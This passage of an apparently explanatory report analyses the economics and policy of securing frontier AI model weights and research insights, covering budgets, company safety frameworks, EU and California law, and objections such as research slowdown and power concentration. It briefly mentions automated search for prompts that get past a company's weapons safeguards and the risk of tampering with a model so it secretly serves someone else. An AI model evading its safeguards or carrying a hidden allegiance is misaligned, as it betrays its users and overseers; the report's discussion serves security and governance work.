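This table does not include the owner's loss. A company could lose a fortune from a theft that no state would find worthwhile, or lose little from the theft of a model that a state badly wants. A security budget based only on the company's loss can therefore be too high or too low.

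The table probably understates the spending needed, because a thief who faces better security can mount a bigger operation. A company also doesn't know V. But the table suggests that moderate security can achieve more than the Gordon–Loeb model implies, because a thief who expects to lose money doesn't attack at all.

### What to protect first

A company with several assets should spend each million where it removes the most expected loss, which isn't always where the risk is greatest. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an imaginary appliance maker with two sets of data worth $100 million each. Without new spending, one has an 80% chance of a breach and the other 20%. The company spends $3 million on the first and $4 million on the second, because spending is assumed to reduce risk much faster for the more vulnerable data, to about 1% after $3 million.

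Suppose a company's weights and insights are each worth $10 billion and each have a 30% chance of being stolen. Insights are harder to guard, so a million dollars initially removes only a fifth as much risk from them as from the weights (α = 0.002). The company should spend its first $124 million entirely on the weights. Beyond that, it should spend on both, and a total budget of $448 million should be split almost equally.

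Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise expect companies to choose different protection levels for weights and insights. Their example is a company that protects its weights at the fourth level but its insights only at the second, because it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. They also say that a company must suitably protect its weights before it can protect its insights.

Basic measures come first for every asset, since the first two levels disrupt work very little. The third level for insights is harder because it requires formal compartments, screening of new employees and monitoring for unusual behaviour, and it bans personal devices from AI research. Defence contractors already work this way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the fourth and fifth levels a fundamentally different way of operating.

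Once the basic measures are in place, what a company protects next should depend on the likely thief. The weights matter most if the thief is a poor state, which can't do much with training methods. A near-peer like China could use the methods for years, so against it a company should protect its most valuable insights about as carefully as the weights of a public model. The company can identify those insights by estimating how long each will stay ahead of published work and how many future models each would improve.

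A company needs to protect its model's answers mainly when it sells them. If a public model is a few months ahead of the free ones, large-scale distillation (training another model on its answers) may cost the company more than theft of the weights would, and limiting distillation doesn't require shielded buildings. If only the company's researchers use the model, the money should go to protecting weights and insights.

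### Protection that lapses as the gap closes

Strong security for an old model is mostly wasted if anyone can download something equally good. In the earlier example, theft stopped being profitable once the model's lead over free ones fell below about four and a half months. By that arithmetic, a model that starts nine months ahead needs its strongest protection for about the first four and a half months. Moving it to ordinary servers afterwards would free the most secure ones for its successor.

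A company should measure the gap between its model and open-weight models by the most dangerous thing its model can do. Open-weight models trail further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, so a model can look obsolete on a general index while it is still worth stealing for cyberattacks. The company also can't know in advance when a free equivalent will appear, so it should wait until one exists and has passed the relevant tests before relaxing security.

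Even a stolen copy of an old model may help a state find weaknesses in systems that still use it. Many security measures also protect more than one model. If a company relaxes its checks on staff because this year's model is ageing, it may hire someone who steals next year's. It makes more sense to relax measures that restrict the use of one model, such as keeping it on an isolated network, and to keep those that protect the whole company.

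### What the companies have promised

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These documents describe how each company plans to manage the risks of more capable models, and most of what they contain is voluntary.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own goals, which appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic lists security first among the roadmap's four areas and defines it as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. In April the company said it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects to find unconventional ways of making security much stronger.

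Anthropic also reports, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which goals it has finished or changed. One goal was to automate the search for prompts that get past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic completed it in October, almost three months early. That goal concerns misuse by customers, so completing it is little evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights.

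Opinions differ on whether the new structure is an improvement. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the new structure leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releases, because the company decides for itself whether its argument for releasing a model is good enough. His criticism has some force for security, because a goal to improve gives outsiders much less to check than a promise to withhold a model until its protection reaches a stated level.

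OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework ties security to what a model can do. A model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs stronger security controls. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified adequate controls. The framework doesn't use RAND's security levels, so it is hard to tell which attackers the controls should stop.

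Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) recommends roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. None of these levels would stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. The framework also warns that one company's security is worth much less to society if its competitors don't match it.

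A company may also slow down to improve its safeguards. In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The new safeguards concern unauthorised hacking and may not be meant to prevent theft. Still, six weeks is half of a three-month lead, a considerable sacrifice for a company with close competitors.

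### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice from July 2025 explains one way to comply, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

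Under the code, a company must say which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. The code doesn't require SL5 or any other level on RAND's scale.

The code also exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This crude rule avoids wasting money on protecting obsolete models, but whether a model is exempt depends heavily on how the company compares capabilities. For example, a model could be worse overall than a downloadable one and still be better at finding software flaws.

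California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The focus on unreleased models is sensible because they are usually worth the most to a thief. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

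SB 53 counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A company that discovers a quiet theft by an intelligence service may therefore have no duty under this law to report it. A $1 million penalty is also less than 0.1% of the $1.18 billion cost of extra security in the worked example. The law requires companies to describe their security and punishes false descriptions, but it doesn't set a minimum standard.

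### Objections to heavy security

#### It slows research

Researchers who can't discuss their work with colleagues make fewer discoveries. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong protection for insights was costly, but they disagreed about whether it was worth it. People with a background in intelligence mostly considered measures such as soundproofed rooms essential, while some traditional cybersecurity specialists doubted this.

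As a rough comparison, suppose security rules slow a company's research by 5% but eliminate a 30% annual chance of a theft that would bring a rival two months closer. The company loses about 0.6 months of progress a year to the rules. The expected loss of lead from theft is also 0.6 months a year, so the rules only break even. A 20% slowdown would set the company back 2.4 months a year, most of a three-month lead, and no plausible reduction in theft would make up for that.

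The objection is therefore strong against giving ordinary insights the top levels of protection. It is much weaker against giving weights that protection, because researchers can usually work with a model without being able to copy it. The objection also rests on the goal of staying ahead. If the main worry is instead what a thief would do with a dangerous model, some lost progress may be acceptable.

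#### It concentrates power

Under the strictest security measures, only a few cleared people would know what the most capable models can do, and a government might choose who gets clearance. Those people could misuse the models with little chance of an outsider noticing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two colleagues, lists exclusive access to powerful AI as one way a small group could seize power.

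The same paper recommends strong security, since a thief or a disloyal employee could also tamper with a model so that it secretly serves someone else's interests. A company can keep its weights in an isolated building and still tell the public about its models' abilities, let outside evaluators test them and protect employees who report abuses. But managers may use security as a reason to refuse all three, so rules that require strong security should also require outside scrutiny.

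#### Open models have benefits

Many businesses depend on open-weight models. A law requiring SL3 protection for every capable model would ban open-weight releases of those models, because developers can't secure weights they have published.

Good free models also make theft less attractive. They reduce V by giving everyone, including the would-be thief, most of what a theft would have brought. Publishing them is worthwhile if the fear is that a rival will gain a short-lived commercial advantage. But if a model could help many people do something terrible, publishing it would cause more harm than a theft by one state that kept the model to itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar distinction for insights, between spreading a method that improves medical reasoning and spreading one that makes weapons easier to develop.

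So the case for heavy security applies to models that their developers have good reason to keep closed, but it doesn't show which models those are.

#### A determined state will get in anyway

One objection to spending on security is that the money is wasted if the best attackers can defeat any defence. The second family of functions in the Gordon–Loeb model makes this objection precise, because spending does little there when v, the chance that an attack succeeds, is very high. With L = $10 billion and α = 0.01, a company should spend about $2.1 billion if v is 90%, but nothing if v is 99%.

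Giving up on security makes sense only if theft is almost certain to succeed and a great deal of money would barely change that. Few experts believe this. A state that could steal any one model can't mount its best operation against every company every year, so a company that makes itself expensive to attack may escape. Security also reduces the number of states that can succeed, and stopping North Korea is worth something even if China can still get in.

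The objection does count against spending on half-measures for a model that is a top-priority target for a leading state. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need government support. The SL5 task force hopes to reach it sooner, in 2028 or 2029. If a company builds an extremely dangerous model before SL5 is possible, no budget will protect it adequately, and it may be safer to delay building it.

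### Who should pay

A company has good reason to spend as much on protection as its own losses justify, which is $448 million in the worked example. For it to spend more, someone would have to change its incentives.

| Arrangement | Security spending | Remaining chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The company counts only its own loss | $448 million | 5.5% |
| Courts make it pay for a fifth of outside losses | $817 million | 3.3% |
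| A rule requires the best level for society, or a subsidy pays 90% of extra costs | $1.63 billion | 1.7% |

Liability makes a company pay for harm that others suffer after a theft. Its advantage is that the government doesn't need to know which security measures work. But victims would have to learn that the attacker used a stolen model and prove which company it was stolen from, which is nearly impossible if an intelligence service used it secretly. The assumed recovery in the table is therefore only a fifth of victims' losses. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, so liability works worst for the largest disasters.

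Rules can achieve the same level of security without waiting for a disaster. A company also loses less ground to its rivals by spending on security if they must do so too. But officials have to choose the level, and nobody can measure v for a top state attacker. Companies may have good paperwork under a rule that lists measures but still have mediocre security, so outside teams should test the defences as well. American and European rules also can't force a developer elsewhere to spend anything.

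In the example, 90% of the harm falls on outsiders, so a subsidy would have to cover 90 cents of each extra dollar for the company to choose the level of security that is best for society. If it covered only spending above $448 million, it would cost taxpayers about $1.07 billion and reduce outsiders' expected losses by nearly $3.4 billion. But companies would have an incentive to relabel ordinary computing costs as security, and many voters would dislike paying some of the richest firms in the world to protect their own property. A levy on AI companies could pay for shared facilities instead.

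Governments can sometimes help companies more by providing services than by giving them money. Gekker and colleagues point out that only governments can provide counterintelligence support or secure sites with classified protection. The US Department of Energy's laboratories already guard nuclear materials and could house some AI work. Government hackers could also test a company's defences with methods that private testers don't have. Gekker and colleagues also suggest that governments promise to buy from companies that reach a verified security level, which would reward good security without a direct subsidy.

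Public-private partnerships of this kind often run for more than twenty years, whereas a model may keep its lead for only a few months. Long public commitments therefore make sense for buildings, staff vetting and secure chips, which will protect many generations of models. The company can pay for security measures specific to its current model, with a legal minimum for all companies so that it doesn't lose ground to a careless rival.
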